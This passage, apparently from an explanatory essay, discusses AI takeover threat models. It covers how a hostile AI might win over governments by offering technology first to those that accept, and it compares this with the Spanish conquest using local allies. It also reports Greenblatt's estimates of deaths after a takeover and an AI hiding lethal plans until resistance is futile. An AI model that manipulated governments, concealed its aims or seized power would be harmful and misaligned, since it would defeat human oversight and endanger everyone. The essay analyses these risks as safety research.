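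An offer to favour those who accept first is the most likely to divide people. Shulman suggests that an AI could offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for land, workers and data centres. Patel doubts that any government would be foolish enough to agree. Shulman replies that the AI could provide immediate benefits that a government could check, and could point out that a rival might take the deal instead. Each government might then accept out of fear of the others, even if all would be safer refusing together.

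He compares this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were their local enemies. Spain gradually brought these allies under its rule too. Tlaxcala, the most important of them, never got its independence back, but in return for its help it kept its own council and some privileges for most of the colonial period. A limited offer can be worth accepting even from a conqueror that means to stay, and that makes it harder for everyone else to keep resisting.

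### Whether it would keep people at all

All these offers make sense only if the AI wants living subjects. An AI that did not need people's consent would not need people either, and it might have no reason to rule them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "supremacy" to mean the last stage of automation, when an industry would produce more if people stopped taking part. At that point, human workers are not worth the effort of managing and feeding them.

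In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AIs with aims opposed to their developers' seized power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. If people did not go extinct, he expects about 35 per cent of them to die on average, so the expected toll is about half of everyone alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He describes the piece as rough notes on a very speculative subject.

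He attributes most of the risk of extinction to the side effects of industry, since machines might kill people by heating the oceans or stripping the land for materials. But he thinks an AI could keep everyone alive by slowing its expansion, probably by less than a month, and giving up less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Even a faint wish to spare people might therefore be enough, and he thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least that. It might have picked up some concern for people in training, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing humans.

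One commenter on the essay put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He thinks that training good enough to produce real concern for people would also have prevented the takeover. Nobody has evidence that could settle whether the chance is closer to 15 or 85 per cent. Even on Greenblatt's figures, an AI might kill a large share of people while taking power and keep the rest alive only in shelters on a ruined planet. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is weak, because it would have more to fear from survivors, though it may also spare people to keep human allies for a time.

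The survival inequality suggests that an AI's industry would kill either few people or almost everyone, rather than slowly killing billions while the rest lived on. People who saw the oceans heating up would know that obedience could not save them, so they would have nothing to lose by attacking. They might stop the AI while they still had working armies and factories. If they failed, the AI would have a new reason to kill everyone.

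This reasoning is plausible for an AI that people can still damage. It is weaker for one strong enough to disarm the survivors and lock them up, because such an AI would gain little safety by killing them. It could also hide the danger until it was too late to fight, as the Germans hid the purpose of the deportation trains.

People's usefulness to a hostile AI would protect them for a while. The Sociable reports that RAND researchers listed the ability to survive without human maintainers among four things an AI would need before it could threaten humanity with extinction. Until it had that ability, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its own power supply, so people could believe its promise of survival without trusting the AI. But an AI that needed 50 million workers could kill billions of other people and still have enough. As robots took over the work, the promise would also become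 harder to believe, and people could then rely only on whatever slight wish the AI had to keep them alive.
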